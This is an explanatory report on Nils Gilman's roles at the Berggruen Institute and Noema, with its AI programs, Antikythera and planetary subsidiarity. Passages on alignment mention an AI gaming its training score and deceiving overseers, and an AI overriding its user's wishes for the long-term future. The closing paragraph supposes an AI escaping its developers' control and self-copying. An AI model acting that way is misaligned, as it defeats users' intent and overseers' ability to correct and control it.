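# Nils Gilman's role in the Berggruen Institute's AI programs and in Noema magazine

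## Gilman's posts at the Berggruen Institute and what they covered

Nils Gilman is a historian who joined the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, in 2017 to build its research program. He later became chief operating officer, and by 2026 he was a senior adviser. He is also deputy editor of Noema, the Institute's magazine of long essays and reporting. During his years in management, the Institute had two main programs on artificial intelligence. Transformations of the Human, under its founding director, Tobias Rees, placed philosophers and artists in AI and biotechnology laboratories. Benjamin Bratton led the other, Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of computation. Gilman directed neither program, so how much credit he deserves for their work depends on what his posts let him decide and who else at the Institute influenced those decisions.

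### The Institute and its money

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010. According to the Institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*, it grew out of a meeting in California with scholars, business leaders and political veterans about the financial crisis, the apparent failure of Western political institutions and the rise of China. It added a center in Beijing in 2018 and one in Venice in 2024. Its programs have dealt with AI, capitalism, democracy and planetary problems such as climate change.

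Nicolas Berggruen made his money in property, stocks and hedge funds, starting with repossessed buildings in New York. Monocle's *US philanthropist and billionaire Nicolas Berggruen’s plans to reshape global power dynamics* puts his fortune at about €3 billion. In May 2016 the Berggruen Institute announced a $500 million endowment from the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust.

The Institute itself has never held anything close to $500 million. In the tax filings that ProPublica's *Berggruen Institute* collects, its total assets stay below $11 million in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 it took in $23.7 million, nearly all of it contributions, and spent $18.8 million. Presumably the founder's trust holds the endowment, and the Institute receives money year by year. Granted AI's *Berggruen Institute*, which aggregates filings of this kind, lists a $12.8 million grant from the Nicolas Berggruen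 Charitable Foundation in 2020, when the Institute reported $13.2 million in total contributions. For 2021 it lists only $1.8 million from the foundation, against $14.4 million in contributions, so either the list is incomplete or the money came by another route. According to Lucido Data's *Berggruen Institute*, another aggregator, revenue fell to $10.8 million in 2024 while expenses were $15.3 million, and the Institute's remaining assets of $5.9 million would have covered less than five months of spending at that rate.

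So Gilman's programs depended on continuing transfers, apparently in large part from one donor, who also chaired the board. But the foundation gave its 2020 grant as general operating support, not tied to any project, which would have left the Institute's managers some room to decide how to divide it. An undated breakdown from Granted AI lists $2.3 million for Antikythera, $1.8 million for Noema and $1.6 million for Transformations of the Human.

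### Gilman's career before 2017

Gilman earned a doctorate in history at the University of California, Berkeley. His dissertation became *Mandarins of the Future*, a book about American policy intellectuals during the Cold War and their theory of modernization, which held that poor countries could develop along the path rich ones had taken. In *Nils Gilman*, an interview by Thomas Roueché that TANK magazine ran after Donald Trump's re-election, Gilman called the book's argument a "pretty acerbic take" on the ambitions of mid-century American liberals, but said he had grown more sympathetic to them by the time he finished it. He also said he has never held an academic appointment.

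Gilman spent six and a half years at software companies, including Salesforce and BEA Systems. From 2006 to 2014 he worked as a consultant, starting at Global Business Network, a firm known for scenario planning. Scenario planners write several quite different accounts of the future and test an organization's plans against each one. Gilman still teaches this habit, and in the Per Capita podcast episode *In Conversation with Nils Gilman*, he stressed to Joe Waters the need to challenge the "official future", the story about what comes next that everyone in an institution takes for granted. Much of his consulting was for what he described to Roueché as the "three letter agencies" of the US government, during the late War on Terror and early Obama years.

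He then returned to Berkeley, where he headed an institute for social science research before becoming associate chancellor and chief of staff to the chancellor, Nicholas Dirks. He told Roueché that the chancellor's office was constantly held responsible for things it had no power over, and he credits the experience with shaping his later thinking about which level of a large system should make which decisions. He and Jonathan Blake developed that thinking into planetary subsidiarity, a scheme for worldwide institutions with narrow responsibilities.

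### The turn to in-house research

Gilman met Berggruen in the spring of 2017 and asked how Berggruen wanted people to remember the Institute in 50 years. Berggruen said he wanted it to be a place where the most interesting people were asking the most interesting questions of the time. Gilman found this remarkable because founders of such places usually have a policy or a method to promote.

Gilman told Roueché that the Institute had until then been a convening organization. Its founders assumed that the world had big governance problems and plenty of people with good ideas about governance, and that their job was to bring the two together. After the Brexit vote and Trump's election in 2016, the Institute's leaders concluded that the machinery of government was much more deeply broken than they had thought, and they decided that the Institute should develop its own ideas. Gilman says it brought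 him in to do that.

This account is one participant's memory from about eight years later, and it oversimplifies a little. The activities that the Berggruen Institute listed when it announced the endowment were mostly meetings: a council of former heads of state and technology executives, conferences with China's leaders, and town halls in Europe. But the list also includes fellowships at several universities and the Think Long Committee for California, which published its own set of reforms for the state in 2011 and then sponsored legislation. The Institute also announced the endowment in May 2016, before either vote, and Berggruen already described its purpose as continued investment in new ideas. The political shocks may well have changed what the Institute's leaders wanted from research, but the Institute had the plan and the money to expand before they happened.

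Craig Calhoun, a sociologist who was then president of the Berggruen Institute, named Gilman its first Vice President for Programs. The Institute announced that Gilman would have a growing team and develop programs on "the great present-day transformations in the human condition", along with the ethical choices and social challenges they pose. He would also work closely with Calhoun and do his own research and writing. The theme predated Gilman, whose job was to turn it into programs with staff and budgets. When Calhoun retired in June 2018, the Institute credited him with helping to establish that core agenda.

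### What each post covered

As vice president of programs, Gilman led the research program and directed the resident fellowships, according to *Nils Gilman*, a contributor biography from American Purpose. By then he was also deputy editor of Noema, which launched in spring 2020. He held both titles in March 2022, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residency*, a notice from that month about the stay in Italy during which he and Blake worked on their book. Directing the fellowships gave him a direct say in whom the Institute supported, though perhaps not for the whole period. The 2022 tax filing lists another employee under the cut-off title "Director Of Fellow", so someone else was probably running the fellowships day to day by then.

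SOIF's undated speaker page, *Nils Gilman*, lists him as senior vice president for programs, which looks like an intermediate step. He then became Chief Operating Officer and Executive Vice President, directing the Institute's day-to-day activities while keeping the research program and the Noema job, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Nils Gilman*. That biography lists *Children of a Modest Star*, his book with Blake, as forthcoming in 2024, so he must have been promoted before the book came out, and the page is badly out of date as a guide to his present position.

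In 2025 the Institute launched a book imprint, Berggruen Press, whose first title was *The Planetary*, a collection of essays that Gilman edited. The biography accompanying the Hoover Institution's *Oral history interview with Nils Gilman* (May 2025) still lists him as chief operating officer and adds the title of executive editor of the press.

Gilman's posts changed between May 2025 and 2026, though his biographers give neither an exact date nor a reason. By 2026 he was senior adviser to the Institute, deputy editor of Noema, and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel, according to World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman*. He also hosts Futurology, the weekly podcast that the Berggruen Institute started in 2025 as a companion to Noema. The Institute's *A global network of thinkers navigating change through ideas* lists a lecture he gave at its Venice center in June 2026.

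It is unclear what a senior adviser at the Berggruen Institute decides. The Long Now Foundation's *Nils Gilman* lists his new title, senior adviser, with his old duties of directing the Institute's daily activities. Most likely, somebody updated the title and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the page is not good evidence that he still runs the Institute.

Even at his most senior, Gilman shared authority with several people. Berggruen was chairman. Dawn Nakagawa, the Institute's first employee, became its president. According to the Democracy & Culture Foundation's *Dawn Nakagawa*, she develops strategy, launches projects, and oversees finances and operations. Those duties overlap heavily with Gilman's as chief operating officer and head of research, and the two job descriptions don't show which of them made the final decision on starting or ending a program. Gilman's pay weakly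 suggests that the Institute valued the research side. He is the highest-paid employee in every filing from 2018 to 2023 that ProPublica lists, with $396,728 in 2023 compared with Nakagawa's $285,114. The titles in those filings don't clarify who had authority, since they still list Calhoun as president in 2023, five years after he retired.

Gilman led the research program and oversaw its program directors, including Rees and, from 2022, Bratton. It is therefore fair to hold him partly responsible for the Institute having such programs and keeping them going. That does not mean their ideas were his, since Rees developed the approach of Transformations of the Human and Bratton had his own theory of computation.

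His position at Noema, deputy editor, was more junior. Noema's *Nathan Gardels* confirms that Gardels is editor-in-chief. He previously edited the magazine's predecessor, The WorldPost. Kathleen Miles is executive editor and, according to Noema's *Kathleen Miles*, leads the team that launched the magazine. Gilman's biographers don't specify what the deputy editor decides. An article on AI in Noema is therefore not evidence of Gilman's views, or even that he chose to publish it, unless he wrote it or someone involved has described his part.

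### The planetary and the global

Gilman's original job description allowed for research and writing, and that work produced the idea most clearly his own, a distinction between "planetary" and "global" matters based on human intention. Global flows are things that people move around the world on purpose, such as goods, money, services and ideas. Planetary flows also circle the Earth, but nobody intends or directs them. The examples he gave Roueché were viruses, space junk, plastics in the oceans and blooms caused by nitrogen.

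Two of those examples show that the distinction is not between the human and the natural. People make plastic and launch satellites, but no one intends or steers the drifting debris that results. Gilman argues that the distinction matters for government because existing international institutions were built to manage global flows and are not fit to handle planetary ones. In his experience, people grasp the distinction fairly easily but get stuck on the claim about institutions.

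Gilman has also distinguished planetary issues from global ones by timescale. The Long Now Foundation's *Thinking in Planetary Time*, summarizing a talk he gave in January 2025, contrasts human-centered global issues with planetary ones, such as climate change and biodiversity, that unfold over geological epochs and evolutionary history. This definition does not fit all his examples, since space junk has existed only within living memory and a new virus can spread around the world in weeks. The test of intention fits them all, so it is the safer definition.

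The word has annoyed even sympathetic listeners. Gilman told Roueché that Jane Harman, a former congresswoman who spent years on the House Intelligence Committee, said to him over lunch, "I love the idea, but I hate the term." He asked whether she had a better one. His fuller answer is that writers in the 1970s and 1980s spoke of "interdependence" and "transnational" relations, and that many people also found "globalization" weird and full of jargon when it arrived. He dates its first appearance in The New York Times to 1985. Readers do get used to words, so this is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the term is ugly. It is less help against the suspicion that the new word adds little to "global", which Gilman can only answer with the distinction between the two.

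Gilman does not include artificial intelligence among his examples of the planetary. It comes up only once in his conversation with Roueché, when he imagines technologies that might rescue the world and make his own ideas obsolete. One is an AI that works out how to destroy viruses that jump from animals to people. On the intention test, AI at first looks more global than planetary, because companies design the models, buy the chips and choose where to build the data centers.

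## Putting philosophers and artists in AI laboratories

Tobias Rees, who founded Transformations of the Human in 2018, studies the concepts people take for granted and how they change. He thought AI was undermining one of the most basic, the distinction between humans and machines. In an interview for Flaunt's *The Past is Always Tense, the Future Perfect*, he pointed out that "culture", "politics" and "civilization" got their modern meanings only after about 1750. In his view, people use such words to describe what makes humans more than nature or machines. Machines that learn do not fit that scheme, and neither do the microbes that live in the human body. Rees wanted to find where the old vocabulary failed and use those places to invent a new one.

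He had earlier organized two large workshops for famous engineers and philosophers, and he called the result "a colossal failure" because there was no conversation. So in the new program, engineers and philosophers would belong to the same group and meet every day. Anyone who came across a sign that AI was also a philosophical or artistic project was to raise it with the others.

### How the placements worked

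According to the Berggruen Institute, the program at first had two kinds of fellowship. Junior researchers with a postgraduate degree went into AI and biotechnology laboratories for three years, subject to annual review. More senior academics, writers and journalists spent time at the Institute in Los Angeles or Beijing and joined the program's working groups. The Institute recruited the senior fellows itself. How it chose the junior fellows is less clear, though Rees told Flaunt that he looked for philosophers, artists and anthropologists who were eager to think beyond the categories that universities are built on.

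In the laboratory, a fellow watched the engineers work, joined their discussions and looked for philosophical questions that the engineers were dealing with, often without realizing it. The final and vaguest step of the plan was to feed the findings back into the design of AI. A fellow could raise a point directly with an engineer, but the laboratory seems to have had no procedure for turning it into a change to a system, and no obligation to respond.

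The program was fairly small. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $226,667 for a fellowship on "AI and the Human" that ran from February 15, 2019 to February 14, 2022, according to the foundation's *Transformations of the Human*. The partnership placed scholars at MIT and in a group shared by New York University and Facebook AI Research. Two other researchers joined the everyday robot project at X, Google's experimental projects lab, where engineers were trying to build machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Rees sat on that project's advisory board.

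Some of the program's partners were not laboratories. The Berggruen Institute sent the anthropologist Francis McKay to AI4ALL, a nonprofit that works to make the AI field more diverse, for a three-year study of AI's effects on identity and culture. McKay also wanted to find out which underrepresented communities might benefit from AI4ALL's education programs. The Institute announced at the same time that Transformations of the Human had joined the Partnership on AI, a membership organization concerned with responsible AI development. Membership gave the program contacts, but it does not show that AI companies took its advice.

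In February 2020 the Institute added a third kind of fellowship, for artists who already worked on these themes. The first ten included Stephanie Dinkins, who planned to store data in synthetic bacteria, and Anicka Yi, who planned to build robots that find their way by smell. Martine Syms planned to explore what it could mean to translate Blackness into data points, at a time when facial recognition threatened to worsen racial discrimination. The finished works were to form the core of a Berggruen art collection.

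It is unclear how many of the ten ever worked in a laboratory. According to the Berggruen Institute's press release *Transformations of the Human (ToftH) Announces Its Inaugural Cohort of Artist Fellows*, the fellowship was meant to place artists in AI and biotechnology labs. But the release also describes a looser arrangement in which artists join working groups with scientists, engineers and philosophers while making commissioned art.

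### Jacob Browning in Yann LeCun's lab

The best-documented placement is that of Jacob Browning, a philosopher who had just finished a doctorate on theories of perception since Kant. The institute placed Browning in the New York University lab of Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and chief scientist at Facebook AI Research. Browning began by asking what it would mean to program a computer that cares. The plan was to observe engineers at MIT and NYU and record how ideas about caring came up in their work, including ideas they rejected as technically unfeasible.

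Browning (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the fellowship to 2019–21 and a wider research post at the two universities to 2019–24. Browning and LeCun later published three essays together in Noema, in 2022 and 2023, and a 2023 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which a program must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The original question about caring comes up again in the title of their last Noema essay, *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*.

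The placement produced a real collaboration, which Rees's workshops had not. It is harder to say whether Browning changed how LeCun builds AI. Their August 2022 essay argued that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never approximate human understanding, according to Noema's *Jacob Browning*. That prediction looks riskier now because language models have become far more capable, although it was about understanding and about systems that learn only from text. LeCun has kept to the same general view. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The published work is consistent with Browning having influenced LeCun's views, or having mostly helped to put them in philosophical terms.

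### What came out of the program

Most of the program's traceable results are art and writing. According to *Transformations of the Human (ToftH)*, a Berggruen Institute recap of the program's activities in 2020, one of the program's working groups came up with the idea for *Uncanny Valley*, an AI exhibition at the de Young Museum in San Francisco. Five of the ten artist fellows had work in it, and Browning and the artist Philipp Schmitt made a timeline of AI for the catalogue. The program also supplied several pieces for Noema's first issue, including *AI Must Explain Itself* by the research fellow Nicole Rigillo. Rees was then the magazine's art and philosophy editor.

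Rees also did a little policy work. He took part in an Aspen Institute round table on AI, whose 2020 report includes his question about what it would mean to build AI that "has a world". He then joined the advisory board of a related Aspen project and helped organize a series of salons for members of Congress.

No laboratory is known to have changed an AI system because of a fellow's findings. The program's stated aim was to feed its findings back into AI, so the Institute had good reason to announce any example, but its recap lists exhibitions, talks and appointments. A change could still have gone unrecorded, since engineers rarely write down where an idea came from and a remark over lunch can affect a design.

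### Gilman's part

Gilman's contribution came mostly before the placements. Flaunt credits him with "solidifying" the Institute's four program areas, which were democracy, capitalism, geopolitics and the transformations of the human. Rees directed the last of these. When Flaunt asked him about its practical use, he credited Nicolas Berggruen with the idea that it should produce new concepts of democracy and capitalism.

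In a 2018 newspaper article, Gilman raised a more directly political question about who would hold the "decision rights" over AI and gene editing. A philosopher could spend years studying how AI affects the concept of the human without having to answer that question, so the article is a better guide to Gilman's interests than the program is.

He came closest to Rees's subject in *Making Sense of the Unknown*, an essay he wrote with Maya Indira Ganesh, a researcher at Leuphana University and a fellow of the program. It appeared in the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI 1* (2020), a collection that followed an October 2019 meeting at the foundation's Bellagio Center. Gilman and Ganesh start from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's claim that people have no direct access to reality and so cannot think without metaphors. A metaphor makes something new easier to grasp by likening it to something familiar,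 but it also draws attention to some features and away from others. People who forget they are using one can make bad decisions.

Their historical example is the 1965 debate within Lyndon Johnson's administration over Vietnam. Some officials compared Vietnam to Munich, where appeasement had failed, and wanted the United States to escalate. Others compared it to Korea and wanted to avoid another quagmire. Gilman and Ganesh think both comparisons misled people. Their remedy is to name the comparison openly, then state how the present case resembles the earlier one and, more importantly, how it differs. They take this from *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's book on how policymakers use history.

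They apply this to proposals for regulating AI. Calling for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, implies that a government agency should inspect and approve AI applications through a set process. Calling for "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, implies that companies should regulate themselves. Gilman and Ganesh say these nearly opposite proposals both hide the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a distinct industry or set of products. Companies build it into all sorts of things, so it is unclear what a single agency or trade body would be in charge of.

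This is a good objection to a regulator for "AI" as a whole. It is weaker against a regulator that reviews particular models or uses, which is closer to the role of the FDA, which approves individual drugs, not chemistry in general. The essay doesn't discuss this narrower version.

Other metaphors in the essay concern what AI is. The saying that "data is the new oil" makes data sound like a natural substance with value of its own, and hides who produces and owns it, and under what conditions. The artist Şerife Wong collected pictures from searches for AI and found many that echo Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, with AI as a god or a divine spark. Others present AI as a partner, showing a robot shaking a person's hand. Yet most of the pictures use cold blues, greens and purples, which suggest something unnatural. Gilman and Ganesh conclude that the meaning of AI will emerge from such contradictions,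 and they don't try to pick the right image.

Gilman and Ganesh also say that the metaphors vary between countries. They write that people in China tend to see AI as a sign that the country is regaining its place in the world, while people in the West more often see it as a Frankenstein's monster. People in Japan see robots as friendly, and Buddhists there have even held funerals for AIBO, Sony's robot dog. These are very broad generalizations, and the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal, but they lead to the essay's most practical claim, that governments must understand one another's metaphors before they can agree on global rules for AI.

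"Must" is probably too strong. Governments often sign the same treaty for different reasons, and two countries could agree to restrict a weapon without sharing a view of what AI is. More plausibly, knowing the other side's metaphors helps negotiators avoid misunderstandings. The essay's general advice, to use several metaphors and not decide policy by any one of them, doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

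In the essay, Gilman and Ganesh also cite Rees for the idea that lively, clever machines could feel like "annihilation" to people who believe that humans are more than machines. They end by hoping that a better understanding of AI will lead to more adequate concepts of what humans are, which was the purpose of Rees's program.

### After the Institute

Rees took the program out of the Institute in 2021. With support from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, he planned a seven-month school in the San Francisco Bay Area for up to 12 academics, technologists and artists. They would study the history of concepts such as "human" and "machine", then how new technology disrupts those concepts, and finish with an internship alongside the program's researchers. The Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human (ToftH) Launches a Pilot Project* describes the internship locations as "client sites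 like Google and Facebook". The word "client" suggests the program had come to see the companies partly as customers.

The program became an independent nonprofit, and the school opened on December 1, 2021, according to the Berggruen Institute. Each student received $40,000. If all 12 places were filled, the stipends alone totaled $480,000, more than twice the Templeton grant. The listed guest lecturers and outside faculty included LeCun and Benjamin Bratton, who would soon direct Antikythera. *Tobias Rees*, a biography from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, calls the school "short lived but insightful". Rees later founded Limn, a studio for philosophy, art and AI.

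Claire Isabel Webb, a historian of science who was a Berggruen fellow in 2021–22, founded and directs the Institute's Future Humans program, which explores what life, mind and humanity may become as AI, synthetic biology and space exploration develop. Its projects include an imaginary planetary system and a science fiction writing workshop, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Claire Isabel Webb*. Webb has also convened a workshop on consciousness since 2023, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Claire Isabel Webb*. Future Humans looks like a successor in theme to the earlier program, and it has commissioned work from Nancy Baker Cahill, one of the ten original artist fellows, but it does not seem to place people in AI laboratories. Webb thanks the Institute's leaders, including Gilman, for their support, but this courtesy is little evidence of what he contributed.

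Rees gave the fullest version of his argument in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview with Nathan Gardels that Noema published in February 2025. Since the 1630s, he says, people in the modern West have defined humans by contrast with machines. The AI of the 1950s to the early 2000s left that contrast in place, because it followed rules that engineers wrote and failed in cases those rules didn't cover. A deep learning system finds patterns in data for itself and can apply them to new situations. Rees concludes that it has a kind of agency without being alive or having a human sort of inner self. If agency can exist without these, perhaps creativity, language and intelligence can too, and then the old way of dividing up the world no longer works.

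A skeptic could accept all of those facts and still think Rees exaggerates. Perhaps "agency" always covered both acting flexibly and having a point of view, and people never had to separate them because they occurred together in humans and animals. If so, AI requires a finer distinction, and calling that the end of a 400-year epoch overstates the change.

Rees is also too quick to dismiss people who doubt that AI is "really" intelligent, attributing their doubts mostly to a defensive "nostalgia for human exceptionalism". That explanation fits Browning poorly. Browning entered an AI laboratory through the program Rees directed and then published a paper subtitled *Why Large Language Models Don't Understand Us*, so the program evidently did not require fellows to share Rees's conclusions.

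As in 2018, Rees wanted philosophers to work alongside engineers, but he now imagined whole laboratories modeled on the Bauhaus, the German school where artists and architects explored what steel, glass and concrete made possible. He admitted in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that most companies still build AI as a machine for automating work, and that "no one knows yet" how to merge philosophical research with AI development. In the Noema interview he complained that very little AI funding goes to such work, and named Antikythera as "one small exception".

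## Antikythera and the planetary program

According to Antikythera, the program began in 2022 with Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, as director. Its subject since then has been what Bratton calls planetary-scale computation, the single system that sensors, satellites, cables, data centers and software now form around the Earth. Bratton asks what computing as a whole is for now that this system exists, a broader question than Rees's, which was what learning machines do to the idea of the human.

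The program takes its name from a Greek device of about 200 BC, found in a shipwreck in 1901, that calculated the movements of the stars and planets. Bratton likes it as an emblem because its users computed to find out where they stood.

### The launch

The Berggruen Institute launched Antikythera in partnership with One Project, a foundation interested in new forms of governance and economics. Noema announced it with *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, in which Gilman interviewed Bratton. The interview's introduction describes Gilman only as the magazine's deputy editor, although he was also a senior officer of the Institute and oversaw Bratton's program.

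The introduction clearly states the Institute's sponsorship, and nobody expects a launch interview to be hostile. Gilman mostly asks Bratton to explain a term or describe a plan, and never asks how anyone could tell if the program had failed. The interview is good evidence of what Bratton thought in 2022, but not evidence that an independent editor found his ideas convincing.

In the interview, Bratton announced a fully funded five-month studio in Los Angeles, Mexico City and Seoul. It ran from February to June 2023, with Beijing in place of Seoul, according to Antikythera's event list. Twelve researchers completed it. Bratton borrowed the format from architecture schools, where students can design buildings that nobody will build, and he thought software needed the same freedom. His ideal project would leave its makers unsure whether it would be the best thing in the world or the worst.

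Whole Earth Codec, a studio project by Christina Lu, Dalena Tran and Connor Cook, fits that description. They imagined a giant AI model that learns mostly from ecological readings and only a little from data about individual people. Such a model might spot a failing ecosystem early. But sensors that monitor a forest closely also record whoever lives there, and putting less emphasis on personal data doesn't solve that problem.

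### Computation as a way of finding things out

Bratton distinguishes technologies that matter mainly for what they do from those that matter mainly for what they reveal, which he calls epistemological technologies. A telescope, for example, does very little to the world, but it changed what people believed about their place in it. He thinks computing is both an epistemological technology and an ordinary, "instrumental" one.

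Bratton's main example is climate change, and Gilman asked him how the concept results from planetary-scale computation. No one can see the global climate. Weather stations, ships and satellites take readings, and supercomputers use them to simulate the Earth's past, present and future. Scientists can then run a simulation with and without human emissions and compare the results. He concludes that the idea of climate change is itself an achievement of planetary computation.

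That goes too far, because the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Scientists needed computers to work out most of the detail, such as how quickly the warming would come, where it would be worst and how much of it people had caused. This weaker claim is enough for Bratton's purposes, because governments argue about the detail.

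### Five research areas

Bratton gave Antikythera five research areas. He presents them as subjects for study and rarely draws policy conclusions from them, so the implications for governing AI described here are partly inferred.

*Synthetic intelligence* is his term for what most people call AI, including the long-term effects of building language models into large platforms. He suggests that these models could become a kind of public utility on which whole industries depend. If so, governments would have to worry not only about what chatbots tell their users but also about access, price and reliability, as they do with electricity.

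*Hemispherical stacks* are the rival computing systems forming around the United States, China and other powers. Each stack runs from minerals and energy through cloud services to the individual user. In their introduction to a collection of scenarios about these stacks, Bratton, Chen and Likavčan point out that cloud platforms now do work that states used to do, such as verifying identities and making maps. They think a state's power to govern increasingly depends on its ability to build such systems, not that states are withering away. A country that rents all its AI from abroad can still pass an AI law, but it will have less leverage over the companies it regulates. Any global agreement would also have to hold between systems built to compete with each other.

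*Recursive simulations* are models that change the thing they model. If a government cuts emissions because of a climate projection, the projected future becomes less likely. As officials come to rely on AI simulations, someone has to check the models and someone must have the authority to overrule them.

*Synthetic catallaxy*, the area closest to ordinary politics, is about economics. "Catallaxy" is Friedrich Hayek's word for the order that emerges when people trade without a central plan, and Bratton wanted to study what happens when computers take over some of the pricing and planning. His examples include prices that count pollution and universal basic services in an automated economy. For AI policy, this raises the questions of who gets the gains from automation and who sets the goals of a system that allocates goods. One Project co-hosted a salon on the subject in Mexico City in April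 2023. The Berggruen Institute's *Antikythera* has since replaced the area with "planetary computation" in its list of five themes. The Institute gives no reason.

*Planetary sapience* is the idea that humans and machines together could give the Earth a kind of intelligence about itself, and use it to keep the planet livable. By this standard, a good AI system serves the long-term future, even when that means not doing what its user wants. This standard is hard to turn into a rule because governments disagree about what a livable future should contain and who should pay for it.

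### What should align with what

In a lecture in London on June 28, 2023, Bratton applied these ideas to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The lecture marked the end of the first studio, and Bratton greeted Gilman, who was in the audience. Antikythera published the text as *After Alignment*.

Bratton sees a contradiction in popular views of AI, which present it as both too human and not human enough. Popular AI ethics treats AI as a mirror of society, with all of society's biases, while discussions of alignment treat it as dangerously unlike us and call for tying it to human values. He argues that alignment should run both ways. AI should adapt to human wisdom, and human culture should adapt to what AI reveals, much as it adapted to the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. He accepts alignment as a practical method for making systems work, but rejects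 it as a guide to where machine intelligence should go in the long run.

The contradiction is not much of a problem, because one hiring model can pick up prejudice from old personnel files and, as a separate fault, learn to game the score its developers train it on. Bratton calls his contrast a cartoon and says he means to add to research on ethics and alignment, not replace it.

A more serious problem with two-way alignment is that it confuses beliefs with goals. Astronomers changed their beliefs because of what they saw through telescopes, but the telescopes had no goals. An AI system may have goals, or at least act as if it did. People can accept its discoveries without giving it any say in what they should want. They also need a way to tell a real discovery from a mistake or a deception, and they should least of all rely on the word of a badly aligned system. So two-way alignment seems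 to require a good deal of ordinary alignment first.

In the same lecture, Bratton criticized the open letters of spring 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. He said there is no pause button and no one in overall charge for the signatories to petition. He added that "Who is in charge is the right question" and hoped that the letters' real purpose was to raise it. He also scorned European regulators, who in his view write laws for past problems and worry too much about individuals' data.

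### The journal and Agentworld

In 2025 Antikythera started a peer-reviewed journal and a book series with MIT Press. The series includes *What Is Intelligence?* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who also sits on the journal's editorial board. Antikythera's masthead lists Bratton as editor-in-chief and the Berggruen Institute as a supporter. Gilman is neither an editor nor a board member. He contributed scenario fiction to *Hemispherical Stacks*, a form that traces a technology's effects through economies and institutions, without heroes or plots. The form suits Gilman, a former scenario planner, although the collection's editors complain that the think tanks that pioneered scenario planning are now too protective of existing institutions.

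Bratton's main project in 2026 is Agentworld, a study of societies in which AI agents greatly outnumber people. In *Agentworld Brief*, Bratton asks readers to imagine 8 billion humans living with 800 billion or a trillion artificial minds of roughly human ability. The brief is also a call for papers for a special issue of the journal. The first article, *The Superdark Factory*, appeared on September 8, 2026, and asks what it would mean to govern a factory that sets its own objectives.

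The brief contains Bratton's clearest statement on AI governance. He writes that alignment is best served by "deep and rapid diffusion rather than pre-coordination from above". In his view, people discover what AI is good for by using it, and institutions change in response. A table shows the shifts he has in mind, from "Humans in charge" to "Omnidirectional delegation", and from preventing problems by modeling them in advance to finding them by running into them. On one page he gives only two estimates, a high probability of "weird" and a low probability of "doom".

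There is a reasonable case for this. Rules written before anyone has used a technology often address the wrong dangers, and they can protect the companies that helped write them. But learning by running into problems works only when people can recover from them. A school that loses a term to a bad AI tutor can replace it, but if a system helps someone release a dangerous virus, the release can't be undone. Bratton's position therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the chance of doom, and he doesn't argue for that estimate on the page where he gives it.

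Gilman points out that a courtroom's roles and procedures let it work without every judge being brilliant. He wants institutions for AI agents designed in the same way, with roles that a person, a group or an agent could fill. He admits that legitimacy will be an "acute" problem, since agents may be opaque and act too fast for people to oversee each decision. He proposes further institutions to coordinate the others, but doesn't say who would appoint them.

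In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also argue that progress will come from societies of humans and agents, which will need institutions for cooperation, conflict and governance. The preprint lists Bratton with both Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team and Antikythera. Antikythera has also set up a venture arm, Diffusion, to direct money and talent toward new companies. Bratton therefore makes the case for rapid diffusion from inside organizations that may gain from it, though these ties don't make the case wrong.

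### Giving each problem to the right level

In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), Gilman and Blake propose planetary subsidiarity, a scheme that starts from problems rather than computers. Subsidiarity is the principle that the smallest unit able to handle a task should handle it. They extend it upward to planetary institutions, for the few problems that nothing smaller can manage, and downward to cities and regions.

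Gilman and Blake explained how they would divide the work on climate change in an interview with Long Now (2024). Cutting emissions belongs at the planetary level, because exhaust from a car in Los Angeles affects the climate in China and Africa. Adapting to a warmer climate depends on local conditions. Los Angeles faces heat, fire and drought, so it has more to learn from Perth or Cape Town than from Miami, which faces hurricanes and rising seas and has more in common with Manila. Gilman and Blake would therefore have cities with similar problems form networks across borders. Blake imagines a mayor in an emergency calling such a network before calling Washington. National governments would remain, mainly to manage economies and distribute what they produce, but they would lose the right to ignore the harm they do to planetary systems.

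They argue that this is less utopian than it sounds, since almost half the world's people did not live in nation-states at the end of World War II. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54 percent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with its own military, but that never happened. This history shows that nation-states are not eternal, but not how to get them to give up power. Someone also has to decide which level a problem belongs to, and governments that stand to lose authority will fight over that decision.

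Neither Gilman nor Blake applies the scheme to AI in the Long Now interview, and Gilman doesn't in his later conversation with Roueché either. In the Long Now interview, AI comes up mostly as a tool, such as for interpreting sensors that detect stress in the forests of the Sierra Nevada. Gilman also expects many kinds of machine intelligence to interact with human and animal minds one day, but he calls the consequences for governance "pretty unimaginable right now". Blake borrows the phrase "planetary sapience" from Bratton, whom he calls a colleague, and cites Bratton's view that the remedies for climate change will have to be man-made, like the problem.

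The scheme could easily be extended to AI, though this is inference and not Gilman and Blake's proposal. As with climate change, different levels of government would have to handle different parts of the problem. A planetary body might handle dangers that one country's mistake could impose on everyone, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and copies itself across the internet. National governments would deal with lost jobs and the taxation of AI companies. A school district could decide whether children use AI tutors and share what it learns with similar districts abroad.

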